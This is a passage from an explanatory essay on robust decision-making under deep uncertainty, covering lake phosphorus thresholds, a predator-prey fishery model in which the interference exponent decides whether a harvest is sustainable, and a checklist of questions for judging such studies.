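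The planner must also consider the inflow. If an average inflow of 0.03 has a probability of only one in ten, the lower release is better only when the probability of a threshold exceeds about one half. Uncertainty about both the threshold and the inflow can justify a release that uncertainty about just one of them would not.

A detailed model of one lake can help narrow this doubt. *Predicting ecosystem state changes in shallow lakes using an aquatic ecosystem model* describes such a test for Lake Hinge in Denmark. The analysts ran the model for 60 years at each of 75 phosphorus loads, from 98 percent below the baseline to 50 percent above it, starting once from clear water and once from murky water. If the starting state makes no difference at any load, the model has no hysteresis. *Food-web stability signals critical transitions in temperate shallow lakes* uses another detailed model,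 in which the starting state matters for loads between 1.3 and 3.7 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre per day. After a collapse in that model, the load would have to fall by about two thirds before the lake cleared. Such tests still depend on how the model describes the lake.

The analyst should also keep a goal that accounts for gradual damage. Norberg and colleagues warn that a wrongly assumed threshold can make slow change seem safe. In the 2015 study, lakes at phosphorus levels of 0.06 and 0.21 both count as fully reliable, and only the goal of low average phosphorus distinguishes them.

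A release rule reduces the need to know whether the threshold exists. The single-curve rule from the earlier example was made for a lake with b = 0.42. If b is actually 0.7, the lake can absorb more phosphorus. With a natural inflow of 0.03, the rule then settles at a release of 0.046 and yields about 0.017 a year, more than twice as much as a steady release of 0.02. The same rule still protects the lake if b is 0.42, so the town can use it without first deciding which kind of lake it has.

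### Harvesting a predator's prey

Hadjimichael, Reed and Quinn (2020), in *Navigating Deeply Uncertain Tradeoffs in Harvested Predator-Prey Systems*, moved from lakes to fisheries. Their model has two fish species, and people catch the prey. *Fisheries Training 0*, a tutorial based on the study, gives the equations, written here with g for the prey's growth rate:

dx/dt = g·x·(1 − x/K) − αxy / (y^m + αhx) − z·x

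dy/dt = c·αxy / (y^m + αhx) − d·y

The variables x and y are the stocks of prey and predators, K is the largest prey stock the sea can support, and z is the share of the prey caught each year. Predators meet prey at rate α, take time h to eat each one, turn food into young at rate c and die at rate d. The exponent m measures how much predators interfere with each other's hunting. At m = 0 each predator hunts as if it were alone, and at m = 1 its catch depends on the amount of prey per predator.

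The tutorial shows three sets of parameters. One leads to steady coexistence, one to endless cycles and one to the extinction of both species. All three sets differ in many parameters at once, so they don't show which one matters. Changing only m, and adjusting α so that each model has the same steady stock before fishing starts (184 prey and 174 predators), isolates the effect of the assumed interaction. The other values come from the tutorial's steady case. The table shows where the stocks settle if people then catch prey at a rate of 10 percent a year:

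| Interference m | Encounter rate α | Prey | Predators | Yearly catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.010 | 158 | 104 | 16 |
| 0.7 | 0.079 | 90 | 63 | 9 |
| 1.0 | 0.370 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A fishery manager could not tell the three models apart by surveying the steady, unfished stock, yet the same harvest is sustainable in two of them and wipes out both species in the third. At m = 1, even a harvest of 4 percent a year ends in extinction. If the search assumes m = 0.3 but m is actually 1, the manager would be choosing among trade-offs between catch and predators that do not exist.

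Hadjimichael and colleagues also find that small changes in the uncertain factors can alter the dynamics enough to invalidate a candidate strategy. They report that classical assumptions make the estimated trade-offs unstable, and question whether such trade-offs can inform people's preferences. This is a problem for MORDM because stakeholders set their requirements after seeing the trade-offs under a single baseline.

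The finding fits Yodzis's argument in *Predator‐Prey Theory and Management of Multispecies Fisheries* (1994) that the form of a population model matters at least as much as its parameter values. In the 2020 model, a single number, m, covers a range of forms, so an analyst can include the form in an ordinary stress test.

The tutorial also gives a condition that it calls necessary for coexistence:

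α·(hK)^(1−m) < (g − z)^m

Its own steady case breaks this condition, since the left side is 1.11 and the right side is 0.73. An analyst who screened parameter sets with this condition would discard some stable fisheries.

The assumed interaction doesn't always matter this much. *A novel model of predator-prey interactions reveals the sensitivity of forage fish* compares the assumption that small fish eat their predators' eggs with the assumption that the predators only weakly control the small fish. The best policy depended strongly on the assumption when small fish were cheap and less so when they were expensive. The best long-run harvest rates were close to those from models that ignore the interaction, although the best joint policy cost the predator fishery more than 25 percent of its profits. The study compares only long-run equilibria, so it can't show a collapse that happens before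 the system reaches one.

Some recent work leaves out uncertainty. *Mid-term bio-economic optimization of multi-species fisheries* (2025) can represent competition, predation or both, but it assumes a deterministic environment. A manager could use its harvest plan as a candidate in a stress test, much as the lake town can use the MEU strategy.

### From studies to decisions

Neither the lake study nor the predator-prey study was part of an actual decision. The lake town is imaginary, and Hadjimichael's group teaches its fishery problem as a game. Lake Mendota is real, but Carpenter and Lathrop estimated a probability distribution for its threshold and did not run a many-objective search. Carpenter and colleagues present the result as support for existing efforts to cut phosphorus.

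It is also uncertain whether the displays help people decide, and Singh and colleagues knew of no formal test in 2015. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning residents to see either the MEU plan alone or all the strategies with their stress-test results. Each resident would first state what they want from the lake, and the researchers would then check how well the chosen strategy meets those goals in states of the world that the resident had not seen. This would be better evidence than residents' satisfaction with a display, because people may like a chart that misleads them.

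Such a test should also check what residents believe after looking at the charts. Some may mistake the share of states in which a strategy fails for its probability of failure. People who see only one trade-off curve may also overlook its uncertainty. The fishery example suggests drawing the curves from several models side by side and asking whether residents still prefer the same strategy.

Norberg and colleagues argue that when ecologists stay divided over tipping points, policymakers can pick whichever view suits them and still say they follow the science. An analyst can make this harder by reporting which strategies do well whether or not a threshold exists.

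### Questions for judging a finished study

1. Does the real system have the threshold in the model? The lake tests included only irreversible lakes.
2. Did the analyst vary the factors that matter most? The 2015 study kept b fixed.
3. What lies just outside the tested range? The compromise strategy fails at an average inflow of 0.04, which the stress test left out.
4. What happens after the last year? Under the MEU strategy, the town probably loses its lake just before the century ends.
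5. Did every method get the same information? The MEU search used one inflow distribution, and the stress test used nine.
6. Who set the performance requirements, and did anyone relax them until a strategy passed?
7. How badly does a strategy fail? The pass count in the lake study does not show this.
8. Does the study present a share of states as a probability? The utility strategy's failure rate of 33 percent depends on which inflows the analyst lists.
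9. Would a slightly different strategy still pass? The closest neighbors of the compromise were much more fragile.
10. Could the plan respond to measurements? The schedules in the 2015 study could not.
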